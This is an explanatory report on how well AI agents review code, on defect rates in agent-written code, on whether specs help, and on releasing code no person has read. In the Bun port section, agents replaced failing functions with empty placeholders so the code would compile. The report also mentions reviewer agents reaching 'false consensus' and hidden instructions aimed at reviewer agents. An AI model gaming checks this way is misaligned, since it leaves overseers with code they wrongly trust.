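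Agents that missed a bug had usually opened the file containing it. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. They were less likely to detect bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed source code with tests and settings. They were also less likely to detect bugs introduced by bug fixes, perhaps because they focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it might break.

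The agents could have settled some of these questions by running the program, but Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Running code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that other models missed. In one task it installed development tools and built a small project to prove that a file was missing from the published program. In another it downloaded about 25 archived web pages to test a video downloader. The researchers had restricted internet access, but evidently not completely, so an agent could conceivably have looked up a fix. Their AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating.

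Agents also accepted what the author had written. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the author described what a condition was supposed to do in both a code comment and the pull request's description. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. This weakness is serious when agents review agent-written pull requests, whose descriptions sometimes include changes that aren't in the code. One remedy is to have the agent review the code before it sees the description, but then it can't check whether the code does what the author intended.

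### A fresh session or another model

A team can have the coding agent's own model review the code, either in the same conversation or in a new session that sees only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 work samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. It measured F1, a score that is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. A new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, and a second review in that conversation scored 21.7%. The difference between the first two scores isn't statistically significant, so the clearest lesson is to avoid repeating reviews in the same conversation.

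Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, later added reviewers from other companies to check material written by Claude Opus 4.6. One fresh Opus session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Opus sessions found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and that small difference could be due to chance. The improvement over two Opus sessions may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from mixing models. On code alone, however, the fresh Opus session had the highest F1.

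These results need some caution. Song excluded one set of reviews after failing to establish where the text came from, and the remaining Opus reviews have no raw output to check them against. A program scored the findings and could credit one for pointing at the right line without identifying the error.

The order of the models can matter more than the mixture. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 competitive-programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The reviewer couldn't run the draft, and it returned a final program instead of comments. These are the shares of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

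| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three failing programs but broke 13 working ones. Claude's reviews of GPT's drafts helped a great deal, but the pair still did slightly worse than Claude alone and cost nearly twice as much. A team with access to both models would have got the best results by having Claude write the code and skipping the review. However, the tests used short puzzles, which are far from real projects, and a reviewer that only comments can't break a program by itself.

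### A reviewer and a critic

Two agents can also argue about a review before anyone acts on it. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) proposes a method in which a reviewer inspects the code and a critic inspects the review. They exchange text until they agree, and the code does not change during this exchange. The coding agent then edits the code, and a new round begins if the review found problems.

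On 105 programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% without review. Adding a single reviewer left this unchanged, and adding two independent reviewers lowered it to 75%. A design with five agents reached 82%, and the reviewer and critic reached 87%. Qiu and Gill attribute the gain to the interaction between the reviewer and the critic. But their method let the coding agent revise its work repeatedly, while the set-ups with one or two reviewers allowed only one revision, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

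The reviewer and critic did worst when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. The researchers compared the agents' comments on 100 pull requests with those of human reviewers, and the pair had an F1 of 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer agent. In one case the critic reported a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. A person who saw only the final verdict would think two agents had checked the change and approved it.

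They then changed the prompts to make the critic say whether it agreed, disagreed on the basis of specific code, or had a concern it couldn't prove. The reviewer had to answer such a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted it. F1 rose to 0.533, the best result of the group. This figure may somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same benchmark.

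On SWE-bench Verified, the method raised the share of solved tasks from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, however, the reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a certain function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The coding agent then added the function, removed a setting that other code needed, and failed a task that it had solved without review.

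In CRBugBench, asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more complete list of findings, still ranked by severity, raised its detection rate from about 57% to 63% at no extra cost. Combining three Sol reviews raised it to about 61% and cost more than three times as much. The new prompt made almost no difference for Opus 5, which already writes longer reviews.

### When two reviewers miss the same bug

Two reviewers protect a team much better than one only if they miss different bugs. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of bugs that each reviewer misses, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely. The probability that both miss a bug is:

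*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The best agent in CRBugBench missed about 28% of the bugs. With two such reviewers, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are both 0.28, and the formula gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Probability that both miss | Bugs missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 28 |

The second reviewer would catch 20 of the 28 bugs that the first one missed if their misses were independent, but only 10 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

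Programs written separately can fail on the same inputs, because different people can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. Engineers had hoped that such programs would fail independently, which would make a majority vote among several versions very reliable. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

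Besides the specification, language models share much of their training text. Song cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If the same holds for code review, better reviewers will each miss fewer bugs, but adding a second one will help less than the formula predicts for *r* = 0.

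In Song's counts, the fresh Opus session found 56 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. These counts give a rough estimate of 0.3 for the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If two agents as good as Opus 5 had that correlation, both would miss about 14 of every 100 bugs.

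In CRBugBench, three reviews from different models were no better than three from the same model. The mixed group found about 60% of the bugs within five comments, and the three Sol reviews found about 61%. This may partly be because the agent that merged the reviews could discard correct findings. But adding models sometimes can't help, as with the Selenium bug, where all of the models read the same misleading comment.

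People also miss some of the same bugs as the agents, though the overlap is perhaps smaller than it is between agents. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.17 between the misses of human reviewers and those of Opus 5 on CRBugBench. This comparison is rough because the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, and they couldn't include bugs that no one has found yet.

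The correlation between the reviewer and the *writer* is probably the bigger problem. The bugs in CRBugBench come from established projects and go back to 2015, so people presumably wrote most of them. When an agent reviews agent-written code, the bugs left in it are ones that a similar model missed while writing. The reviewer could catch a smaller share of those bugs, and the benchmark doesn't measure this.

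### People who start from a machine's review

A team could combine human and agent review by showing people the agent's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 experienced developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 faults in the programs, from duplicated code to wrong logic. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. They started the rest from a review that was presented as automatic and listed every planted fault.

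On average, the developers kept about seven of nine ChatGPT comments. Their final reviews reported more problems than those written from scratch, but the additional problems were mostly minor. In both groups, the median review identified half of the planted faults, which independent developers rated as more severe than the other problems. ChatGPT had already found 42% of these faults on average, so the developers who started with its comments added little.

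Developers who started from ChatGPT's review also commented on fewer different lines, 371 in total compared with 484 for those without help. Separate reviewers of the same program therefore tended to discuss the same lines, which can make them more likely to miss the same problems. Starting from a review didn't save time or make the developers more confident either.

GPT-4 is a weak reviewer by current standards, and most of the planted faults were problems of structure or documentation, not bugs. A better agent would give people a better list, and developers who received the complete list usually reported every fault on it. But this also suggests that the final review is about as good as the automatic one. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automatic review only after they have submitted their own. This keeps their reviews independent but requires a full human review of every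 change.

### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made human review redundant for most changes. He would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and let everything else merge once an independent agent has approved it.

His first premise is that agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people can. His evidence on finding defects comes mostly from studies of older review tools and from SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write fixes. CRBugBench provides better evidence than he had. Agents were better than human reviewers at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at catching maintainability problems, which matter to a team that has to work with the code for years.

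The other goals are harder to hand over to agents. Monperrus points out that an agent can write explanations and documentation for every merge, but somebody still has to read and understand them. In the experiment with the Trio library, people who could use an AI assistant learned less than those who worked without one. Monperrus also lists the team's awareness of changes as a goal but gives no separate argument for it. He concedes that teams may lose informal conversation and would need other ways to keep it, such as pair programming.

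The second premise is that human review of agent-written code is unworkable. Reviewers approve what looks correct because real scrutiny takes too long, and the queue grows as agents write faster. The evidence on overloaded reviewers largely supports this, but it counts against having people review everything, and a team could instead have them read fewer changes more carefully. Monperrus would also have people step in when an agent reports uncertainty. An agent that misses the ownership check in the download feature would have no uncertainty to report. He partly admits this when he notes that a model may silently approve a faulty change.

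Third, he argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, since agents' reviews are "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable" and leave fewer and fewer bugs for people to find. The reviews are cheap, but they aren't deterministic. Three fresh sessions of the same model found 56, 37 and 29 of Song's planted errors. People also still catch bugs that agents miss. The best agent found 71.9% of the known bugs in CRBugBench, and adding the human reviewers' catches raised this to 82.1%. Whether the additional ten percentage points justify the reviewers' time depends on how much harm a bug would do. An online shop, for example, can tolerate a misaligned button but not a leak of customers' orders.

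Monperrus accepts that a model may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and suggests specialised reviewers for security. To catch other missed defects, he proposes requiring approval from several agents, possibly based on different models. This would help, but less than if the agents' errors were independent. It would also raise more false alarms, because any one agent could block a change. It would not reliably stop an attacker who hides instructions to the reviewers in the code, a risk he says no current defence fully removes.

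The pace of improvement is the best argument for his view. If agents halved their misses again in the next five months, they would find about 86% of CRBugBench's open-source bugs, more than people and the best agent now find together. Two data points don't make a reliable trend, though, and the company's code was still much harder for the agents. The CRBugBench paper currently supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. It advises teams to build a similar test from their own past bugs and repeat it as models change. Including changes with no known bugs would also let teams count false alarms.

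## Defects in agent-written code, and whether specifications reduce them

Benchmarks for review agents consist of known bugs. A team that stops reading diffs also needs to know how many bugs its coding agents introduce, and whether better specs would reduce that number. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program, so researchers count things that are easier to observe.

### What can be counted

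Two of the usual measures are *static analysis*, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, and *cyclomatic complexity*, which is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, roughly one plus the number of decision points.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | Whether a project accepted the change | Whether anyone read it |
| Reverts | Changes that someone later undid | Faults that nobody noticed or that a later change repaired |
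| Later bug fixes | Repairs that developers labelled as such | Unlabelled repairs and undiscovered bugs |
| Static-analysis warnings | Patterns that often cause trouble | Tidy code that does the wrong thing |
| Vulnerabilities | Known kinds of insecure code | Broken rules that are specific to one application |
| Complexity | Number of paths through the code | Whether the program needs those paths |
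| Duplication | Repeated blocks of code | Copies that differ in wording |

Nobody would fix the missing ownership check in the online shop's download feature until a customer noticed it. A static-analysis tool would probably raise no warning, because it has no information that orders belong to customers. Omitting the check also improves the complexity score, because the check would add a decision. The faulty version scores at least as well as a correct one on every measure in the table.

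The merge rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the least informative. Most agent-written pull requests in popular repositories have no recorded review, and when maintainers examined agent-written changes that had passed tests for a METR study, they would have rejected about half.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) also points out that pull-request datasets omit projects that switch pull requests off and include fewer outside contributions from projects that limit them. If maintainers do this because agents send them too many poor changes, the data miss some of the worst cases. The paper also warns that Faros' count of changes merged without review could rise even if people reviewed every change outside the pull request.

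Some researchers count maintainers' complaints instead. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) searches 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests that maintainers dismissed as slop, then sorts them by hand based on the discussion of each. This method can capture faults that no tool detects, but only if a maintainer looked at the change and complained.

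Other measures are less directly related to defects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares the quality of agent and human pull requests using six counts, including changed lines, comments and time to merge. A pull request may take a long time to merge because the code is bad, or because the reviewer is careful or away.

### Defects in public repositories

Much of the recent work draws on AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) describes a collection of pull requests written by OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. The study runs the static-analysis tool SonarQube on Python changes meant to fix bugs, to find new problems they introduced. It divides the number of issues by the size of the change. Otherwise, an agent that writes longer changes would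 look worse even if its code were equally good line for line.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers agents' "silent" pull requests, meaning those that nobody discussed. About 60% of them left the number of static-analysis issues unchanged. Among the rest, more generally added issues than removed them. Devin was an exception, and so were Copilot's accepted pull requests, none of which changed the count. Duplicated code was among the most common issues.

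An increase in issues doesn't show that agents write worse code than people, because almost any change that adds lines will add some warnings. Accepted and rejected pull requests had much the same kinds of issues, so maintainers don't seem to have accepted changes on the basis of the warnings. A merged change is therefore not necessarily cleaner than a rejected one.

Augment Code's *what is spec driven development* cites a study, revised in April 2026, that tracked 464,900 issues introduced by AI in 6,299 repositories. About 105,000 of them (22.7%) were still present in the latest versions of the repositories. Developers had fixed the rest or deleted the code that contained them. Judging whether AI-introduced issues last unusually long would require the same figure for issues that people introduced.

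Older comparisons with human code come mostly from vendors. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* repeats two figures from 2025. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones. Faros reported that bugs per developer rose by 9% with AI use. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a blog post about Codex, quotes Faros as finding that developers using AI also completed 21% more tasks. If both Faros figures describe the same developers, bugs per task fell by about 10%. Users may still be worse off, since they encounter the total number of bugs.

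*Speed at the cost of quality*, a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, is more informative about maintenance because it makes comparisons over time. According to the summary in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the projects produced code faster only temporarily, but the increases in static-analysis warnings and complexity persisted. This is consistent with the extra complexity eventually slowing the developers down, although the novelty of a new tool could also have worn off.

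The Cursor study appeared at a 2026 conference, so it presumably covers mostly older models. More recent evidence is mixed. At the company with the productivity mandate, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly while AI came to write most of the code. That is reassuring about sudden breakage, but reverts are a poor measure of slow decay, because developers don't usually revert a change just because it makes later changes harder.

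### Working code that isn't secure

Security figures vary widely with the test. Claudino and colleagues cite an early study by Pearce and colleagues, who had first-generation GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs in 89 situations where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Augment Code gives later results in which 9.8% to 42.1% of generated snippets had at least one vulnerability. It also cites a 2025 catalogue of 43 types of weakness in code from three assistants.

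Those assistants mostly completed short pieces of code. A current agent can search the repository for existing security checks and run tests, so the old rates are a poor guide to its output. But it also writes far more code per request, so it can make mistakes in how parts of a program fit together, which can't appear in a single snippet.

A benchmark that scores only security can mislead, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure, while one that scores only function can miss vulnerabilities in programs that work. Each program has to be tested for both, because users need to know how many programs work and are also secure. If an agent writes 100 programs, of which 80 work and 60 have no known vulnerability, that number could be anywhere from 40 to 60.

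A spec can turn some security problems, such as the missing ownership check, into ordinary functional ones that a test can catch. Ten of the 15 practitioners Claudino and colleagues interviewed strongly agreed that each security property should have its own entry in the spec. One disagreed, saying that agents are already trained to be careful about security. That training may prevent common mistakes, such as storing a password in plain text, but an agent can't know from training alone which employees a bank allows to see which accounts.

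### Projects with better specifications

Advocates make much larger claims. EY's *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* says that specs cut delivery times by up to 50% "and defects by 40", presumably meaning 40%. Its summary gives no source for either number.

Hill tested such claims in *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026), which covers 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work from signs in the pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description. They don't report Hill's findings, and they caution that the results aren't directly comparable with research on spec files.

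A linked issue or a list of requirements in a pull request is an unreliable sign that the code was written from a spec. The issue may be a single sentence, and an agent may write the requirements after it has finished the code. A developer can also work from a detailed spec and never mention it in the pull request. Random mislabelling of this kind tends to hide a real effect, so a null result wouldn't show that specs are useless. A positive result would be ambiguous too, because teams that link every change to an issue are probably careful in other ways.

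Claudino and colleagues studied 114 repositories whose specs were meant to guide an AI agent. Two researchers scored each repository from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, for a maximum of 30 points. Seven of the qualities come from an international standard for software requirements, and include whether a requirement has one clear meaning and states how someone can check it. One of their examples requires results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", which gives both a time limit and the network size it applies to. The other three qualities concern how the spec, plan and tasks fit together.

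When both researchers scored the same repositories, they gave identical ratings about 80% of the time. The team then divided the repositories into three groups and compared their medians:

| Measure | Lowest scores (18 or less) | Middle (19 to 22) | Highest scores (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines, according to SonarQube | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
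| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |

The first row is the study's strongest evidence that good specs go with fewer defects, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a commit as a bug fix if its message began with a word such as "fix" or "hotfix", so the share of fixes depends on how developers write their messages. The share also falls if a project adds more features while fixing the same number of bugs. Multiplying the medians gives about 111 fixes for the well-specified projects (11.8% of 942 commits) and about 90 for the others (20.4% of 439). Medians don't multiply exactly, but the well-specified projects may have fixed more bugs in total.

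The results also don't improve steadily with the score. The middle group has almost the same share of bug fixes as the lowest, and the most vulnerabilities of the three. The gap in bug density between the top and bottom groups could easily be due to chance. Across all the repositories, those with better specs had slightly fewer bugs per line, and the score's correlation with the share of bug fixes was −0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings. The significance tests were also one-sided. They looked only for effects in the expected direction, which makes it easier for a result to pass.

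The bigger difficulty is that the best-specified projects had about four times as many contributors as the worst-specified ones. More people can mean more testing and review, and a larger team has more reason to write things down. Claudino and colleagues suggest that clear specs may also attract contributors, but they acknowledge that having more contributors could lead to clearer specs. They didn't adjust for team size, programming language or project age, and they treat the associations only as a source of hypotheses.

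Every repository in the sample had specs, so even if the associations were causal, they would show only that good specs are better than poor ones, not that writing any spec is better than writing none. The method also does not separate commits made before a project adopted its specs from those made afterwards.

The interviews suggest how a spec could prevent defects. One practitioner said that missing constraints had forced the redesign of large subsystems. Another described an agent that received only a database design and copied it throughout the rest of the program because it had no other guidance. But another participant thought agents could now work out many details themselves. If so, detailed specs will become less useful as models improve, at least for decisions with an obvious answer.

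### Giving the agent a spec, or more context

An experiment can avoid the problem of team size by giving the same task to the same model with and without a spec. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) did this for 32 features in five open-source projects. In one configuration, the agent went straight from the request to the code. In another, it first wrote a spec, a plan and a task list, following GitHub's Spec Kit. A third configuration added checks to this workflow. Before each stage, an agent collected evidence from the repository, and after each stage, another checked, for example, whether the files named in the plan existed.

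The coding agent used the model MiniMax-M2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated each result from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability, with these averages:

| Project | Straight to code | Spec first | Spec first, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airflow | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.44 |
| Dexter | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| FastAPI | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.52 |
| Plausible Analytics | 3.30 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
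| Strapi | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.69 |
| All 32 features | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.66 |

The paper's headline gain of 0.15 points is the difference between the last two columns, so it measures the effect of the checks. Writing a spec raised the overall average by only 0.05 points, with gains in three projects and losses in two. Runs with a spec also had a time limit of 90 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for runs without one. Each feature ran only once in each configuration, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be noise.

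Human evaluators didn't confirm the benefit of the checks either. Taghavi and Bhavani showed them pairs of anonymous pull requests for six of the features. Of the 60 votes, 19 favoured the version without checks, 8 favoured the version with them, and 33 were ties. Six features are too few to prove that the checks made the code worse, but the votes cast doubt on the judging model's preference. The projects' existing tests nearly always passed in every configuration, which shows that the agent rarely broke old behaviour, but those tests don't check whether the new features were correct.

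In this experiment, nobody read the draft specs to notice missing decisions or correct wrong ones, which is the part of spec-driven work that many practitioners value most. The agent wrote the specs for itself, and a program approved every plan automatically. The result is evidence against expecting much from specs that an agent writes and uses without human input. The experiment didn't test what happens when an engineer who knows the bank's policy rewrites the fee rule.

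Other researchers have tested standing instructions, which many repositories keep in a file called AGENTS.md that an agent reads at the start of a session. The file covers the project as a whole, including how to run the tests and which conventions to follow, rather than the feature the agent has to build. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that such files didn't help agents complete significantly more tasks on two benchmarks, although the agents mostly followed the instructions and explored the code and tested their work more thoroughly.

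The result shows that an agent can follow a document without solving more problems. If an agent fails because it can't find the cause of a bug, knowing how the project names its files won't help. The result isn't a reason to avoid writing down a project's conventions, though, because a benchmark that runs tests doesn't measure whether an agent follows them.

How an agent receives a document may also matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares giving the agent the whole AGENTS.md file with giving it a hint and letting it look up pages as needed. In one repository, both methods use the same text. In the others, the pages come from a broader, automatically generated wiki, so any difference there could be due to the content instead of the method. Studies of specs could have the same problem if the group with the spec also received more information about the code.

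The blog post on Codex reports a result more favourable to specs. WiseSpec, a system by Zhao Tian, corrects the task's specification before the agent begins, which reportedly improved the rate of resolved tasks by 13.17% with the same model and tools. If the tasks resemble those in SWE-bench, part of the gain may come from adding details that the tests require but the original description left out, a flaw OpenAI found in many of that benchmark's problems. That would still be a real benefit of a complete spec, though a smaller one for teams that already write clear requests.

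### Planning first or reviewing afterwards

A team with limited time might get more from checking the finished code than from preparing a plan. *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches using two small open models, a coding specialist with 14 billion parameters and a more general reasoning model with 32 billion. The test set was 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark, each with a detailed description and examples.

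In the planning arrangement, the reasoning model suggested an algorithm and listed edge cases, and the specialist wrote the code. In the review arrangement, the specialist wrote the code, the reasoning model looked for bugs, and the specialist then had one chance to fix them.

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Coding specialist alone | 78.0% |
| Reasoning model alone | 84.1% |
| Plan, then code | 75.6% |
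| Code, then review and fix | 87.8% |

The score dropped by 2.4 points with planning, which is only four problems. Miller also reports that the plans broke 15 solutions and repaired 14, a net loss of one, which matches the results on the benchmark's original, less thorough tests. Either difference could be chance. Seven of the 15 failures occurred because the specialist used a suggested library function without importing it. A coding agent that runs its program would find a missing import immediately.

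The advantage of review is more convincing, although the comparison overstates it. The reasoning model that reviewed the code was a better programmer than the specialist that wrote it. Letting the reasoning model write the code itself would have gained 6.1 of the 9.8 points, so the pair beat its stronger member by 3.7 points, or six problems. The specialist also received a list of allowed imports in the review arrangement, which may have prevented the most common failure of the planning arrangement.

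Review helped much less on a second benchmark, MBPP+, where it raised the share of solved problems from 67.5% to 69.8%. Most of the 378 problems in MBPP+ have only a one-line description and a single example. Miller concludes that a reviewer needs a detailed spec to recognise a bug. This fits the fee console, where a reviewer can't object to split reversals unless they have been told that the reversals count together. But the two benchmarks contain different problems, so the descriptions may not be the only reason review helped less on MBPP+.

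Miller then had the reasoning model expand the one-line descriptions with examples and edge cases before it reviewed the code. The score stayed at 69.8%. The model could make a spec longer, but it had no source for the missing information. If the same holds for larger projects, asking an agent to expand a vague request is unlikely to make reviews more effective.

The study supports the narrow conclusion that advice about code is more useful when the adviser can see the code. It doesn't show that teams should stop planning. The problems came with correct descriptions, so there was no wrong goal for planning to catch, and each solution was a single function, which needs little coordination. Teams can add a review after implementation and still keep the approval gate before it.

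### The missing experiment

Practitioners' reports that specs made their agents more reliable can't settle whether specs reduce defects, because the models were improving at the same time. A team that adopted specs in February 2026 and compared its results in July could easily have credited the specs with an improvement that came from the models. Agarwal and colleagues mention a team that measured its own spec-driven work and couldn't show that the approach had improved the code.

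Their proposed experiment with a withheld spec would compare three groups on the same tasks and repeat the comparison with several versions of the models:

| Group | Does the developer write a spec? | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spec provided | Yes | Yes |
| Spec withheld | Yes | No |
| No spec | No | There is none |

If the second group does better than the third, writing the spec helped the developer think and so write a better prompt for the agent. If the first group does better than the second, the agent also benefits from having the spec. If the first two groups do equally well, a team could plan carefully and then throw the spec away, unless a later reader needs it.

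Developers should be randomly assigned to tasks and groups, or those keenest on writing specs will end up in the groups with specs. Developers without a spec also need the same total time as those with one, which they could spend on testing or on a second attempt. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure the effect of extra working time.

The hidden tests used for scoring have to come from a source other than the developer's spec, or code that correctly implements a wrong rule would get full marks. Reviewers should also judge the code without knowing which group it came from.

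Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of changes contain a serious defect without a spec and 20% with one. Researchers would need about 290 changes in each of the three groups, or nearly 900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two hours per change, that is roughly a year's work for one developer. If half of the benefit came from the thinking and half from the document, the difference between one group and the next would be only five percentage points, and each group would need more than 1,000 changes. With 32 features, Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment could have detected only a very large effect on defects.

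A cheaper version of the experiment could collect more data from each developer. Each developer would write an ordinary request, then a spec, and then a second request for the same feature. Agents would implement the feature from the first request alone, the second request alone, and the second request with the spec. Researchers could run each version many times and repeat the test when a new model came out, without more work from the developers. A few developers would have to revise their requests without writing a spec, to show how much a second try helps by itself. This version would leave out the questions developers answer and the corrections they make while an agent works, so it would complement the full experiment rather than replace it.

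Counting defects at delivery would also miss any help the spec gives with later changes, which is one of the main reasons to keep one. A second stage could ask other developers to extend the features several months later, with only half of them given the original spec. This would test whether a spec helps people who took no part in the first conversation, and whether an outdated one misleads them.

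The three groups differ in whether a spec exists and who sees it, but not in how much of it a person wrote. Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing that separately, by counting the defects that tests miss when their acceptance criteria were written by people, written by an agent and reviewed by people, or not reviewed by anyone. This may be the more urgent comparison for a team that no longer reads code, because those tests may be the only thing that stops a faulty change from reaching customers.

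## Releasing code that no person has read

Some teams already release software without anyone reading all of its code. They still need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the software behaves correctly, and how much anyone can trust the result depends largely on where that oracle came from.

### An agent that audits its own work

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change for which no suitable tests existed. Abenhaïm develops a coding agent that runs inside a code editor and has 717,725 lines of code. Closing the panel that displayed a request also ended the request, and much of the code depended on the panel staying open. He wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it later without losing or repeating any of the answer.

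The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a spec from his request, and he skimmed it. The agent then compared the spec with the existing code in 14 separate sessions and made about 85 corrections, some 25 of which are estimates because he couldn't recover all the records. It found nothing in the last session, so he froze the spec. The agent wrote the code in less than two and a half hours and fixed the errors that the compiler and unit tests reported. It then compared the code with the frozen spec in another 17 sessions and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when the agent found nothing in two sessions in a row. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost 2,430 dollars.

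He tried the program himself only after that, and it did what he wanted. The project's older unit tests still passed, but they couldn't check the new behaviour. He saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions. That is a short trial, because a bug that appears in one session out of 20 has a 21% chance of not appearing in 30.

His stopping rule is also weaker than it looks, because the number of corrections didn't fall steadily. The fifth audit of the code produced only two, so the process could have seemed nearly finished. The next ten audits produced 62, more than the first five together, and the last of those ten produced ten. The two audits after that produced none. If each audit has an even chance of catching a particular defect, two in a row will miss it a quarter of the time. Repeating the audit won't catch a defect that the model doesn't recognise as one.

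Most of this work was checked against a spec that the agent had written and that further sessions of the same agent had corrected. Abenhaïm argues that the audits were independent enough because the spec existed before the code did. That makes them a good way to find places where the code departs from the spec, but they can't detect a spec that doesn't match what he asked for. To catch that kind of error, he relied on closing a panel and looking at the result. He was the right person to judge, since he wanted the feature, but his company also distributes the agent. He acknowledges that nobody else has repeated the work and that outsiders can't, because the code is private.

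### Tests that existed before the code

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had a much stronger oracle. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Up to 64 Claude agents at a time did this in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a Claude model that wasn't yet public.

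Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check the finished program from outside, so they worked on the Rust version too. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The agents could also compare their work with the old Zig code. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong.

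Successful compilation alone would have been a poor test of whether the code was correct. When Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He stopped this by changing the instructions, including those for the review agents.

At least 19 regressions still got through, breaking things that had worked before. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and also updated a list of files. The agent translated it into a Rust check that the compiler leaves out of release builds, so those builds no longer updated the list. The debug build worked, but in the release build, some web pages no longer refreshed properly when a developer edited them. In another case, a placeholder number lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

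Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, although it includes only those that someone has found. Sumner compared much of the Rust code with the Zig original and read the agents' translation guide, but nobody could have carefully read the whole change in 11 days, since it added about a million lines. The port is good evidence that a large, independent test suite can replace most of the reading when agents translate an existing program, but a team building a new feature doesn't have such a suite.

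### Factories where agents write the tests

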